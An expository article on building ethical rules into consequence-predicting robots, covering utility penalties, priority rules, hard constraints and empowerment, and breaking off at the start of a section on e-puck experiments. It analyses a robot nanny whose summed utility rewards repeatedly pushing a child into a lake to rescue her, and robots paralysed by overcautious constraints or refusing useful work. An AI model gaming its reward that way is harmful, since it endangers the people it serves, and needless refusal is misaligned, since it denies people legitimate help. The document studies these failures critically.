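# Ethical rules as utility penalties in physical robots that predict consequences

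## How an ethical rule enters a robot's controller

Researchers in machine ethics try to build moral rules into the way machines make their own choices. In one approach, a simulation estimates what each available action would lead to before the robot acts. A formula then turns each predicted outcome into a number, and if a number is bad enough, the robot drops its task and does something else. Alan Winfield, Dieter Vanderelst and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built several such robots, first with e-pucks and then with NAO humanoids. The e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, moved to block another robot that stood in for a person heading into danger.

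All of these are laboratory machines. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, wrote that no ethical robot was yet at work in the real world and that he expected none for some years. The Bristol work also does not address the large problem of where the rules should come from. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, took the rules as given and asked how to make a robot keep them.

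### Where a rule can act

Vanderelst and Winfield represent most robot controllers, despite their differences, as three layers. The top layer sets a long-term goal, such as delivering a package to room 221. The middle layer breaks the goal into tasks, such as following the corridor and opening the door. The bottom layer turns each task into movements. To open the door, for example, the robot raises its arm to the doorknob and turns its wrist. Some simple robots have only this bottom layer. None of the layers involves ethics, so the robot will open the door even when somebody is standing behind it.

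The Bristol group adds an Ethical Layer to this controller, a separate module that receives the proposed behaviour before the robot carries it out. The module can intervene at any of the three levels, testing the goal (taking the package to room 221), the task (opening the door) or the arm movement itself. To test a goal, the module runs a copy of the robot's controller inside the simulation. The copy translates the goal into tasks and movements, and the module checks the outcome of those movements.

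The robot can also use human goals to predict danger earlier. If a woman is running down the corridor to deliver a package to room 221, and opening that door is dangerous, a robot that infers her goal can stop her well before she reaches the door. Vanderelst and Winfield admit that a general model of human behaviour would be daunting to build, but they hope that narrow models will be enough in narrow settings, such as a factory hall.

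Vanderelst and Winfield argue for a separate ethical module on engineering grounds. The same functions could be spread through the ordinary controller, and they think that brains probably work that way. But people can inspect and test a separate module without testing the whole robot, move it to another robot, or swap its rules for a different user. The module also holds the data behind every intervention, which helps after an accident. They call it a fail-safe because it checks behaviour just before execution, but the check relies on a prediction and fails whenever the prediction does.

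### From a rule to a number

Suppose the delivery robot can take either of two routes to room 221 or stay where it is. The short corridor is quick, but the robot would probably knock over a man on crutches who is coming along it. The long route is slow and empty. Prompt delivery has a *utility* (a number for how good an outcome is) of 10, late delivery 6 and no delivery 0. With these utilities, the robot takes the short corridor.

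A *penalty* is an amount subtracted from an action's score because its predicted outcome breaks a rule. If the penalty for knocking someone over is 8, the short corridor's score drops from 10 to 2, and the robot takes the long way, which still scores 6. The *evaluation function* is the formula that turns a predicted outcome into a single score. Here it is a *weighted sum*, which adds task value and penalties on one scale, using weights that set how much each counts.

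A high enough value for delivery can then outweigh the penalty for harming someone. If the package holds medicine that a patient needs at once, the designer might raise the value of prompt delivery to 20. The short corridor then scores 12, and the robot takes it and knocks over the man on crutches. Perhaps a person would defend that choice, but nobody made it deliberately. It resulted from two numbers that somebody may have picked on different days.

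A *priority rule* prevents this. The robot compares its options on harm first, and considers delivery only among those that tie for least harm. Taking the long way and staying put both hurt nobody, but only the long way delivers the package, so the robot takes it however urgent the medicine is. This ordering is also called *lexicographic*, because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

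A *hard constraint* removes the short corridor from the list of options before any scoring starts. In this example, the robot takes the same route as it would under the priority rule. The two approaches differ when every option does some harm, for instance when someone is sitting on the floor of the long corridor and the man on crutches will stumble over the robot if it stays put. Under a priority rule, the robot still picks the least harmful option, but a hard constraint excludes them all, so the designer has to specify separately what the robot does then. A *soft constraint* is one that the robot may break in exchange for a stated loss of utility, so it is equivalent to a penalty.

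Real rules can take this form. Vanderelst and Winfield borrow an example from Michael and Susan Anderson, early workers in machine ethics, in which a robot reminds a patient to take her medicine. If she refuses, the robot should accept her decision as long as the benefit of the medicine and the harm of skipping it are both below a set threshold. Above the threshold, it keeps reminding her. Vanderelst and Winfield say this rule is trivial to write down. It is harder to get the numbers for benefit and harm, which would have to come from a health worker or a database.

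### Generate, simulate, score, override

The Bristol controllers repeat a loop that starts with a list of candidate actions. The ordinary controller supplies some, and a generation module adds others that would never come up while delivering packages, such as stepping between a worker and a dangerous machine. For a wheeled robot, the list can simply be a set of points on the floor that it could drive to. A robot with many joints has too many possible movements to list, so its designers need a clever way to sample them.

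Next, the robot simulates each candidate in its *internal model*, a simulation of itself, other agents and their surroundings. Control engineers use "internal model" in a different sense, which Winfield distinguished from his own in *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014), a post for the robotics website Robohub. The group calls the module that runs these simulations the *consequence engine*. The first version ran on a laptop with a fast wireless link to the robot and simulated about 30 candidate actions every half second.

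The evaluation function then gives each candidate either a number, which is used to rank them, or a yes or no, which only sorts them into admissible and inadmissible. If no candidate is good enough, the result can go back to the generation module to guide its next proposals. For example, if the simulation shows the door of room 221 hitting a person, the module can propose warning her first, and the loop then tests that proposal.

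Last, the module either lets the controller carry on or overrides it. In Winfield's early descriptions, the module can only veto actions. As he outlined in another post on Robohub, the consequence engine inhibits the bad actions, and the robot's usual selection mechanism picks among the rest. The later Ethical Layer can also send the robot to a new goal. The difference is smaller than it looks, because vetoing every action but one forces the robot to take the one that remains. In the humanoid version, the module changes the goal only when the best and worst candidates differ in score by more than a set amount, the *override threshold*. A smaller difference isn't enough to justify interrupting the task.

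Instead of simulating outcomes, a robot can look them up in stored *associations* between actions and results, which a programmer writes in or the robot learns. Looking up usually takes less computing, but it is unreliable in situations that nobody foresaw, where a simulation can still predict correctly. Vanderelst and Winfield's main argument for simulation is that the designer no longer has to list every hazard in advance, because the robot works hazards out as it meets them. This applies only to hazards that the simulator can represent, so a robot whose model doesn't include wet floors will not foresee anyone slipping on one.

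Both methods can be coarse or detailed. An association can be as simple as a table with one known consequence for each room on the delivery round, or as detailed as a neural network that predicts sensor readings after each movement. A simulation can move every agent in a straight line at its present speed, or it can use a physics simulator and perhaps a serious model of how people behave. A more detailed prediction takes longer to compute, and the robot has to finish it while the person is still walking.

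A robot of this kind can fail because its scores do not express the rule, because its predictions are false, or because it is too slow to get there in time even when both are correct. An observer cannot tell from a failed trial alone which of these was the cause.

### Asimov's laws as test material

The rules in the Bristol robots come from fiction. Isaac Asimov worked out his Three Laws of Robotics in 1940 with the editor John W. Campbell, according to Roger Clarke, and first published them in the story "Runaround". In paraphrase:

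1. A robot must not injure a human being, or let one come to harm "through inaction".
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Hardly anyone in the field recommends Asimov's laws as an ethics for real robots. The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, points out that the First Law might oblige robots to roam the world looking for harm to prevent, or lead a robot assistant to wreck its owner's plans because most plans carry some risk. The Andersons rejected the laws because the laws can conflict, and proposed four medical duties whose order changes from case to case. Vanderelst and Winfield reply that one could also reorder Asimov's laws from case to case, but they claim no special status for the laws and expect them to suit few practical uses,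 if any.

The researchers chose Asimov's laws because they are famous and, unlike utilitarianism, address robots directly. The conflicts between the laws are also useful, because each "unless" can be tested with a visible result. An experimenter can order the robot into danger and see whether it goes, then put a person in danger and see whether the robot abandons the order.

Asimov's laws also have an order of priority, which is easy to lose when they are translated into code. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes the Bristol humanoid as assigning a negative utility to every violation, largest for the First Law and smallest for the Third. If a controller added up these penalties, enough small violations could outweigh a large one, which Asimov's wording rules out. The formula that Vanderelst and Winfield published instead leaves the robot's own safety out of the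 score once a person is in danger or has given an order.

### Planners, governors and a change of mind

Computer scientists worked on Asimov's problem well before anyone applied it to a moving robot. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagined a software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90 per cent and does so by deleting irreplaceable files. In another example, a construction robot told to fill a pothole does so but leaves its steamroller in the middle of a busy highway.

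Weld and Etzioni proposed two constraints for planning programs. "Dont-disturb" marks conditions that the agent must never violate, even under direct orders, for example that no file is deleted without a backup on tape. When a step in the plan would violate such a condition, the planner looks for a way to prevent the violation, such as copying the file to tape first, and rejects the step if it finds none. "Restore" tells the agent to tidy up after itself, for example by compressing files again after use, but only as far as the user's goal allows. In the terms above, "dont-disturb" is a hard constraint, and "restore" ranks below the task in a priority rule.

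They considered a utility function but chose constraints instead, because the planner can then stop at the first plan that reaches the goal without violating any of them. With a utility function, it would have to find the best plan, which in the worst case means examining every plan. However, constraints of this kind are less expressive because they cannot describe trade-offs.

Weld and Etzioni also saw that the words "through inaction" are awkward. "Dont-disturb" only forbids the agent from making things worse than it found them. If the agent also had to prevent harm by others, it might refuse useful work and spend all its time checking for danger, and they suspected that users would find it extremely annoying. Their planner also assumed that only the agent changes the world and that the results of its actions are certain. A person walking across the room violates the first assumption.

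In *Governing lethal behavior*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin (2008) set out the thinking behind a control system that would use constraints to keep a robot's lethal actions within the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The U.S. Army Research Office funded the work. The system's best-known part, the ethical governor, sits between the controller and the motors and suppresses a lethal action that breaks a prohibition. Nallur doubts that any known governor could judge whether an attack is proportionate to its military purpose, as the laws of war require. According to Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), Arkin's tests were simulations, not trials on physical robots, and the ethical architectures before their own were built on logic.

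Winfield thought an ethical robot was impossible until 2014. He recalled in 2025 that a simple example changed his mind. If you see someone about to walk into a hole in the pavement, you step in, partly out of good character but also because you can predict where their next steps lead. A robot in your place would be safe if it stood still or turned away, so it would find a reason to get in the way only if it simulated the other person as well as itself. Robot simulators were already a standard laboratory tool, and the new step was to run one inside the robot's control loop while the robot moved. In *Robots with Internal Models*, a 2014 book chapter, Winfield even suggested that safe and ethical autonomous robots may be unattainable without internal models.

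### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

In a post from August 2014, Winfield called his score-maximising robot minimally ethical, and said he did not mean the word in any formal sense that an ethicist might accept. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), he quotes the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who said the robot attends to one kind of moral consideration, the consequences of actions, though it could not choose the right action all things considered. Consequentialist theories, which judge acts by their results alone, suit this design because a simulator can estimate results, while it is much harder to see how to simulate a duty or a virtue.

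Discussion usually starts with four categories of ethical agent that Moor proposed in 2006. An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose actions have good or bad effects, even a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has safety built into its design, like a cash machine that pays out the right amount or an alarm that warns a pilot when the plane is too close to the ground. An *explicit ethical agent* applies general principles to varied situations and can reasonably resolve conflicts between them. A *full ethical agent* also has traits we attribute to ordinary adults, such as consciousness and free will.

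Winfield classes his robot as an explicit ethical agent because it simulates ahead, evaluates the predicted outcomes and selects an action by rule. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) define the classes differently in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*. They hold that a machine that takes a table of numbers for the possible outcomes and computes the best action is still an implicit agent, no more a utilitarian than a pocket calculator is. They also class Arkin's governor as implicit. Under their definition, an explicit agent must behave as some theory of ethical action predicts, but it must also be impossible for anyone to guarantee that it always will.

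One reason the Bristol programme used a separate Ethical Layer was so that engineers could verify it, but under that definition, the better they can verify it, the less the robot counts as an explicit agent. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues seem to have the stronger case about the robots as built, because the programmers fixed every term of the score and the robot cannot evaluate whether the score is a good one. Whether a robot is labelled implicit or explicit also matters for liability. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues argue that when an implicit agent does harm, the law can treat it as a defective product, like a toaster that electrocutes someone, and hold its makers responsible.

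## Theory: when a penalty overrides the task, and what it can miss

### A person, a robot and a hole

A person is walking towards a deep hole that she hasn't noticed. A robot can turn left, drive straight on, turn right or stand still. Driving straight on takes the robot into the hole as well, while turning right makes it bump into her at low speed before she reaches it. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, used this scene to show how a robot could put someone else's safety above its own. They scored the danger in each outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), for the robot and for the person separately, and gave the low-speed collision a 4 for both.

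The table lists their scores. The last two columns show the totals, first with the published collision score of 4 and then with 7 instead.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Sum | Sum if the collision scores 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Winfield and colleagues used a rule instead of adding the scores. The robot first checks whether the person would be equally safe whatever it did. If so, it keeps to the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action least dangerous for her, which here is turning right, since 4 is less than 10. A plain sum picks the same action, because 8 is less than 10 or 20, so someone watching the robot block her path couldn't tell which method it used.

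The two rules can lead to different actions if the collision score, c, changes but is still the same for both parties. The summed penalty is 2c for blocking her and 10 for standing still, so a robot that adds the scores intervenes only when c is below 5. Under the priority rule, the robot leaves its own danger out of the comparison and intervenes whenever c is below 10. A heavier robot might have a collision score of 7. If it adds the scores, it will stand still and let her fall, because 10 is less than 14.

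A designer can favour the person by multiplying the person's score by a weight w before adding the scores. The robot then intervenes when c is below 10w/(w + 1). A weight of 9 raises the limit from 5 to 9, and a weight of 99 raises it to 9.9. The limit approaches 10 but never reaches it, so however large the weight, some collisions slightly less dangerous than the fall will still keep the robot from intervening.

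Once the person is in danger, the published rule allows every action that ties as safest for her, without comparing the robot's own danger scores again. Suppose the robot could stop her either by colliding with her gently or by swerving and ending up at the bottom of the hole. The rule would allow both, and the ordinary controller would choose whichever suited the task. A full priority rule would break the tie by comparing the danger to the robot, which needs perhaps one more line of code.

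The e-puck that Winfield and colleagues built combines a score with separate logic. They scored each candidate position on the floor by adding up potential functions, formulas that act like slopes and draw the robot downhill. One draws it towards its goal. Another, which they made stronger, draws it towards any robot that the simulation shows to be in danger, and is zero otherwise. Separate logic then accounts for the predicted danger to each robot. Anyone who adds ethics to a score will have to work out how much stronger the pull towards a rescue needs to be.

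### How large the penalty must be

Many controllers need a single number for each action. For example, predictive controllers for road vehicles minimise a single objective function, which includes soft constraints as extra terms. If a penalty's weight is large enough, the sum can give the same answers as a priority rule, and one can calculate how large the weight must be.

Suppose a robot scores each action as T − wH, where T is the action's task value, H is its predicted harm, and w is the weight on harm. Let M be the most by which two actions can differ in task value, and let d be the smallest difference in harm that should settle the choice. In the hardest case, the less harmful action is worse for the task by M and less harmful by only d. It loses M on the task and gains wd from its smaller penalty, so it wins only if wd is greater than M. The weight must therefore exceed M/d.

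In the delivery example, prompt delivery was worth 10 and no delivery 0, so M is 10. If harm runs from 0 to 1 and a difference of 0.1 in harm should be enough to override the task, the weight has to be over 100. At exactly 100, the two actions tie. If someone later raises the value of delivering an urgent package to 20, the weight has to be over 200, and they have to remember to change it.

Each further tier has to outweigh everything beneath it, penalties included. Suppose the lower tier covers damage to property, with a weight of 101, the upper tier covers injury to people, and both harms run from 0 to 1. The task and property terms together can now differ by up to 10 + 101 = 111. Dividing by 0.1, the smallest difference that matters, shows that the weight for injury must exceed 1,110. Asimov's three laws would need three tiers above the task, and the top weight would have to exceed 12,220.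 Each tier multiplies the weight by about eleven here, or by about a hundred if the smallest difference that matters is 0.01.

A computer can easily handle weights this large, but the predictions may not be accurate enough to use with them. With a weight of 1,111 for injury, an error of 0.01 in the predicted injury shifts the score by about 11, which is more than the whole task is worth.

The robot doesn't need large weights if it compares the tiers one at a time or drops the lower terms whenever a higher one is at stake. Vanderelst and Winfield used the second method, dropping the term for the NAO robot's own safety.

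### Why some differences have to be too small to count

The derivation relied on a smallest difference in harm. Without one, no finite weight is enough, because for any w, some pair of actions will differ in harm by less than M/w, and the task score can then determine which of the two the robot chooses.

A cleverer formula wouldn't help either. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no function that gives each option one real number, whether by adding or in some other way, can reproduce a priority ordering over two quantities that both vary continuously. At any level of harm, an option that completes the task must get a higher number than one that doesn't, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. Both options at any lower level of harm must get higher numbers still, so the gaps for different levels never overlap. Each gap contains at least one fraction, but there are fewer fractions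 than levels of a continuous quantity, so there can't be a separate gap for every level of harm.

A robot can still follow a priority rule by comparing two numbers in turn, but a single score can replace that rule when harm increases in discrete steps.

A robot with a priority rule also needs a tolerance for small differences in harm, because simulated harms with four decimal places hardly ever tie. Without one, the robot would take a long detour to cut the predicted harm from 0.0312 to 0.0311. But ignoring differences below 0.1 when comparing two routes can make the robot's preferences circular. Suppose routes A, B and C have harms of 0.00, 0.06 and 0.12, and the more harmful routes are quicker. The robot prefers B to A and C to B because they are quicker, but prefers A to C because C is 0.12 more harmful. It's safer to find the least harmful route first, keep every route within 0.1 of it,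 and choose the quickest of those. In this example, that leaves A and B, and the robot takes B.

### Predictions that may be wrong

So far we have assumed that the robot knows what will happen. Usually it has only probabilities, and the standard approach is to multiply each harm by its probability. At a weight of 1,110, a harm of size 1 then cancels the task's full value of 10 once the harm's probability reaches about 0.9 per cent, because 1,110 × 0.009 is roughly 10.

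That may be more caution than anybody intended. The designer chose the weight so that the robot would correctly rank harms that are certain to happen, but the same weight also sets how much risk the robot will take to deliver a parcel. Accepting a 2 per cent risk requires a weight of no more than 500, and at 500 the robot no longer ranks all the certain harms correctly. A strict priority rule on expected harm is more cautious than any weight, because the robot would give up any delivery to avoid one extra chance in a million of hurting someone.

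The hole example also changes if the person might notice the hole. Let p be the probability that she falls in if the robot stands still. Her expected danger is then 10p, against 4 for the collision. The priority rule makes the robot block her when p is above 0.4, while the plain sum makes it wait until p is above 0.8. Under both rules, the harm done by the collision keeps the robot from acting on small risks. If the robot could also shout a warning, scored at 0 for everyone, the priority rule would make it shout whenever p is above zero, so in practice it would shout at everyone.

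Even a good predictor can raise many false alarms. A robot might pass 1,000 people a day, only one of whom is in danger. If its predictor never misses a real danger and is wrong about only 1 in 100 of the other people, it will raise about ten false alarms for each rescue. People who have learned to ignore the robot may then walk round it when it is right. Frequent predictions also create more chances for error. The e-puck ran its simulations every half second, or 7,200 times an hour, so an error rate of one in a thousand would mean about seven false alarms an hour if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because a simulator that misreads a scene is likely to misread it again half a second later, so the errors would come in clusters.

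A cautious robot can also become unable to act. The early design that Winfield described could only veto actions, so if every action were unsafe, the controller would have nothing left to choose from. He therefore introduced graded danger scores, which let the evaluator pass the "least unsafe" action to the controller. Grading doesn't help when a hard constraint forbids any action that might hurt somebody, since nearly every movement might. Such a robot stays in its dock, though a rule that also covers harm through inaction may forbid that too.

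A robot can also get stuck when two options tie. In their slides *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015) describe a robot that dithers between two people who are both heading for the hole. They explain that it has no lasting memory, so it decides afresh each time round the loop. But they thought that remembering the first decision and sticking to it would be "just as bad". That seems too harsh for a real tie, where committing to one person can save her and dithering may save nobody. The criticism is fairer when the situation changes after the decision. A robot could keep to its choice until another option is better by some margin, though someone would have to pick the margin.

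The usual way to handle unlikely harms is to have the robot ignore any with a probability below a cut-off of, say, 1 per cent. But small risks add up. If each trip carries a 0.9 per cent chance of injuring someone, the robot ignores the risk every time, yet the chance of at least one injury over a hundred trips is about 60 per cent. The result also depends on how the programmer divides up the outcomes. A 0.9 per cent chance of hitting the patient and a 0.9 per cent chance of hitting the nurse both fall below the cut-off, but combined as "hitting someone", at about 1.8 per cent, they exceed it. A single cut-off also treats a bruise and a death alike. Limiting expected harm over a whole day would solve most of these problems, but the robot would then have to keep a running total, and might behave more cautiously in the evening than in the morning.

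In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) considered dropping options with very little moral support to save computing time, but saw no sufficient theoretical reason to do so. They also mention the opposite, precautionary policy, under which even the slightest chance that a principle applies binds the robot. A system that uses weights might need infinite weights to implement this policy.

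### The child in the lake

A robot can assign a sensible utility to every state of the world and still behave terribly. *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction* (Yun, Oren and Croitoru, 2022) describes a robot nanny beside a lake. A rescued child has a utility of 0.5, a dry child who was never in danger has 0, and a child in the water has −0.2, a small loss because she might not drown. If the robot adds up utilities and is good at rescuing children, it should repeatedly push the child in and rescue her, because each push and rescue together earn 0.3.

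A reward for rescuing people can give a robot a reason to endanger them. The hole table avoids this by scoring a safe person 0 whether or not the robot helped her. But a robot using those scores may still incur no penalty for endangering someone if it evaluates only the final outcome. Such a robot would knock a child off the path and into a lake if that saved time and she was out of the water by the end.

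Hard constraints can miss the same problem. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) turns three ethical principles into constraints on a robot's plans. The do-no-harm principle forbids plans that cause something bad, but it counts only bad facts that still hold when the plan ends, so it would allow the robot to push the child into the lake and then pull her out. The deontological principle forbids any plan that contains an inherently bad action, so it would stop the robot if someone had marked pushing as bad. The utilitarian principle permits only plans that end in one of the best reachable states. If being rescued counts as good, it would forbid the robot to do nothing when the child is safe on land.

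Unlike the hole table, the do-no-harm principle distinguishes between harm that the robot causes and harm that it merely allows. Krarup and colleagues illustrate this with a runaway train that will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to send it towards one person instead. Do-no-harm forbids pulling the lever but permits letting the five die. In the hole example, the principle would forbid the collision and let the person fall, which is the opposite of what the Bristol robot does.

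Yun and colleagues want the robot's score to reflect its responsibility. They score the whole sequence of states with an *aggregation function* instead of adding up the utilities of each state, and they try three such functions, one of which is the plain average. Pulling a child out of the water averages (−0.2 + 0.5)/2 = 0.15. Pulling her out, pushing her back in and pulling her out again also averages 0.15, so repeating the rescue no longer raises the robot's score, but it doesn't lower it either. If the child starts out dry, pushing her in and rescuing her still scores higher than leaving her alone, with an average of (0 − 0.2 + 0.5)/3 = 0.1 compared with 0.

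The other two functions assign blame. The simpler one adds up the utilities of only the bad states, excluding the starting state because the robot did not cause it, and divides by the number of bad states, this time including the starting state. If a child starts in the water and the robot pulls her out, the score is 0. If the robot then pushes her in and rescues her again, the score is −0.2/2 = −0.1. The more elaborate function also divides each bad state's utility by the number of times that state has occurred so far, so a robot that keeps pushing the child in gets less blame for each new push. Under this function, the sequence with one push scores −0.05.

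Both blame functions remove the reward for pushing, but they also remove the reason for rescuing. In the values that Yun and colleagues calculate, a robot that pulls the child out scores 0, which is a perfect score, and so does a robot that stands on the bank and watches. A robot that goes home while she is still in the water scores −0.15.

Dividing by the number of bad states causes a further problem. Suppose the robot goes home, at a score of −0.3/2 = −0.15, and then does something trivially bad with a utility of −0.01. The simpler blame function now gives −0.31/3, or about −0.10, so the additional bad act has raised the robot's score. Yun and colleagues claim that adding to a sequence can never raise its score under this function, but this is false by their own formula. They describe the work as preliminary and hope that others will continue it.

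Penalties with no reward for rescue seem to work better, provided that the robot adds them up over time. If the penalty is 0.2 for each second a child is in the water and zero while the child is dry, the robot leaves a dry child alone and pulls a wet one out quickly. The score is still the same whether the robot pushed the child in or has just arrived. That distinction matters a great deal when people decide whom to blame, but the robot should do the same thing next in either case.

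### The care robot and its battery

Baum and colleagues describe a case that they think defeats any assignment of utilities. A hospital robot looks after up to three patients in separate rooms, and every trip along a corridor uses battery power. The robot is in one patient's room and must decide whether to resuscitate her or recharge. It has enough power to resuscitate her, but not to return to the charging station afterwards. It is also fairly certain that other patients will need resuscitating later. Recharging can then have the higher expected utility, in which case a robot that maximises utility leaves her to die.

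They argue that at least some ethicists would say the robot should save the patient who needs help now. To those who disagree, they argue that people who saw a robot fail to save that patient would never trust it, and that care robots need people's trust. This second argument against utilities is weaker than it looks, because lost trust is also a consequence and a designer could include it in the score.

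Suppose the robot expects 1.8 later resuscitations if it leaves to recharge, and each life saved is worth V. Staying is worth V and recharging is worth 1.8V. Raising V increases both values in proportion, so recharging still scores higher. But a designer can also assign a penalty W to abandoning a patient. Ignoring any utility lost to a flat battery, the robot then stays whenever W is more than 0.8V. So some utilities do give the answer that Baum and colleagues want in this case.

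No finite W makes the robot stay in all cases. If W is 3V, the robot leaves once it expects more than four later resuscitations. This restates the earlier condition on weights. The penalty must exceed everything the robot could gain by leaving, and there's no obvious limit to how many lives a charged robot might save. The claim therefore holds in the sense that, for any finite utilities, one can invent a hospital busy enough to make the robot leave, but no single hospital would do so for all utilities.

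A priority rule that simply puts lives first would do no better. A robot that compares expected deaths before anything else will recharge at once, because losing one patient is better than losing an expected 1.8. It will stay only if the designer gives the patient in the room a separate tier, ranked above deaths elsewhere.

A hard constraint also works only if its content is right. Baum and colleagues propose one called a *deontic filter*. In their example, the filter leaves only "answer the request" when the request is urgent, only "charge" when the request is minor and the battery would not last for the job and the trip back, and both options otherwise. With this filter the robot resuscitates the patient, and it would do so even if twenty others were certain to die later as a result, because the rule covers only the present request. Readers who object to that result will want to bring back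 some weighing of outcomes.

The filter is also hard to apply in practice because the robot can't determine which requests are urgent. In the example, patients' calls deliberately don't indicate priority, since patients might otherwise call everything urgent, so the robot has only probabilities for what each call is about. Baum and colleagues therefore replace the filter with a calculation. Each possible case supports the options its principle permits, with a strength equal to the case's probability times the principle's importance. For each option, the robot sums its support across the cases and adds its expected utility, then chooses the option with the highest total.

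This is again a weighted sum. Suppose the battery is low and a call has a 5 per cent chance of being a resuscitation, which supports answering, and a 95 per cent chance of being a request for water, which supports charging. Leaving expected utility aside, the robot answers only if the principle about resuscitation has more than 19 times the weight of the one about the battery. If the chance of a resuscitation is 1 per cent, the principle needs more than 99 times the weight.

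Baum and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could verify that such a robot would try to save a life whenever there was the smallest hope. Infinite weights would restore that guarantee, but they would also bring back the dilemmas in which two top-ranking principles leave the robot no permissible action. The researchers think the sum is right for many uses, but that for autonomous weapons and trading systems the filter should override everything, even if the system sometimes stops working. Although they had introduced explicit principles because no adjustment of utilities seemed good enough, they ended up adjusting weights for the care robot.

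### Keeping a person's options open

Every method so far needs somebody to list the harms and put numbers on them. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, suggest measuring how much a person can still do. A person who has fallen into a hole can do much less than before, so a robot that tries to keep her options open has a reason to stop her falling, even if nobody listed holes as a harm.

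*Empowerment* is their measure of this. Formally, it is the *channel capacity* between an agent's actions and its own later sensor readings, meaning the most information that its choice of actions could send to those readings. When results are certain, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent could bring about and notice. A person who can reach eight places in the next few steps has an empowerment of 3 bits. If a robot blocks half of them, she has 2 bits. If she is unconscious, only one outcome is open to her, and she has 0 bits. Random results lower the figure, because an option that may or may not work gives less control.

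Empowerment measures what the agent could do, whether or not it does it. An agent that maximises its own empowerment may choose to stand where it could jump off a cliff, but it will not jump, because it would have fewer options at the bottom. In most of the work that Salge and Polani describe, the agent looks one step ahead and picks the action leading to the state with the highest empowerment.

Salge and Polani match three versions of empowerment to Asimov's laws. The robot protects people by maximising human empowerment, and protects itself by maximising its own. For obedience, they use *human-to-robot transfer empowerment*, which is how much a person's actions influence what the robot senses. A robot that maximises it stays where people can affect it and reacts to them predictably, so they could learn to direct it with gestures. Salge and Polani acknowledge that this falls far short of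 obeying a spoken order.

In one of their simulations, a laser beam stops a person from passing but doesn't hurt the robot. Human empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and blocks it, letting the person through. It is lower when the robot stands right next to the person, in the way. When the robot is too far away to affect what the person can do, all its positions score the same. Nobody programmed a rule about lasers, and the robot has a reason to block the beam only when the person is close enough to want to pass.

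This approach handles the lake case well. A child in the water can do less than a child on the bank, so pushing her in lowers the score at the next step. Pulling her out only restores what she had before, with no bonus for the rescue. The robot also has a reason to act when a child is already in the water, which the blame functions failed to give it.

Combining the three kinds of empowerment into one score, however, brings back the problem of choosing weights. In a computer game that Salge and Polani discuss, two enemies threaten a player and a companion character that the computer controls. The companion maximises a weighted sum of the three kinds. It first gets itself out of danger, then saves the player, and then deals with the remaining threat to itself. This order is sensible because the player has more health and can wait. But with a weaker player or different weights, the companion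 might have saved itself while the player died. The aims can also conflict. In another simulation, a safety mechanism switches the robot off when a person comes near. The person's influence on the robot is greatest around that distance, which is also where the robot's control over itself starts to fall.

Uncertainty causes false alarms here too. In one version of the game, the companion avoided standing in front of the player because its model treated all the player's actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion. Its programmers fixed this by having it assume that the player meant well. A robot that maximises its own empowerment may likewise avoid people only because it can't predict them yet, since its own poor predictions affect its score in the same way as a person's erratic behaviour.

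A robot that protects a person's empowerment can miss harms that hardly reduce what she can do, such as pain or someone reading her letters. It can also have a reason to interfere when people give up options on purpose. An engineer who climbs down a manhole can reach far fewer places than she could on the street, so the robot has a reason to block her way. Salge and Polani intend empowerment as a set of background preferences, secondary to the robot's main job, rather than a complete ethics.

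The measure also depends heavily on how far ahead the robot looks. Salge and Polani think it could lead a robot to stop a bullet or prevent a fall into a pit. To account for something that restricts people now but benefits them later, such as an environmental law, the robot would have to look much further ahead, and the computing time rises steeply with each added step. The robot also needs a model of what the person can sense and do. Their examples of human empowerment are simulations and games. The physical robot they describe followed a person round a room while protecting its own empowerment, and it avoided a narrow gap between obstacles because it would have had less room to move there.

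## Wheeled robots that rescue a stand-in for a human

In the first half of 2014, Christian Blum, a doctoral student visiting Bristol from the Humboldt University of Berlin, programmed e-pucks to act out the scene with the person and the hole. Winfield recalled on Robohub that he had suggested the project because he had talked and written about robots with internal models but had never had the chance to test one. The robot rescued a single stand-in every time. When two stand-ins headed for the hole, it often saved neither, even though it had time to save one.

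### A hole that only one robot could sense

One e-puck, the *A-robot* (A for Asimov), carried the ethical rule. Another, the *H-robot*, stood in for the human. Winfield and colleagues put them in an arena measuring 220 by 180 cm, with a square hole 60 cm across that existed only as coordinates in software. The A-robot received those coordinates but the H-robot didn't, so the H-robot would drive into the hole if it was heading that way.

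The H-robot's program told it to go straight ahead and to turn away from anything that its infrared sensors picked up at close range. It moved at about 7 cm a second, while the A-robot could reach about 10. (Winfield and colleagues print a maximum speed of 1 metre a second, but the distances they report imply a tenth of that.)

A motion-capture system tracked the robots' positions and headings using reflective markers. A laptop fed these into Stage, an open-source robot simulator that needed more computing power than the e-puck had. The laptop also chose the A-robot's next action and sent it over wifi. The A-robot used its own sensors only to avoid bumping into things.

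### Thirty futures every half second

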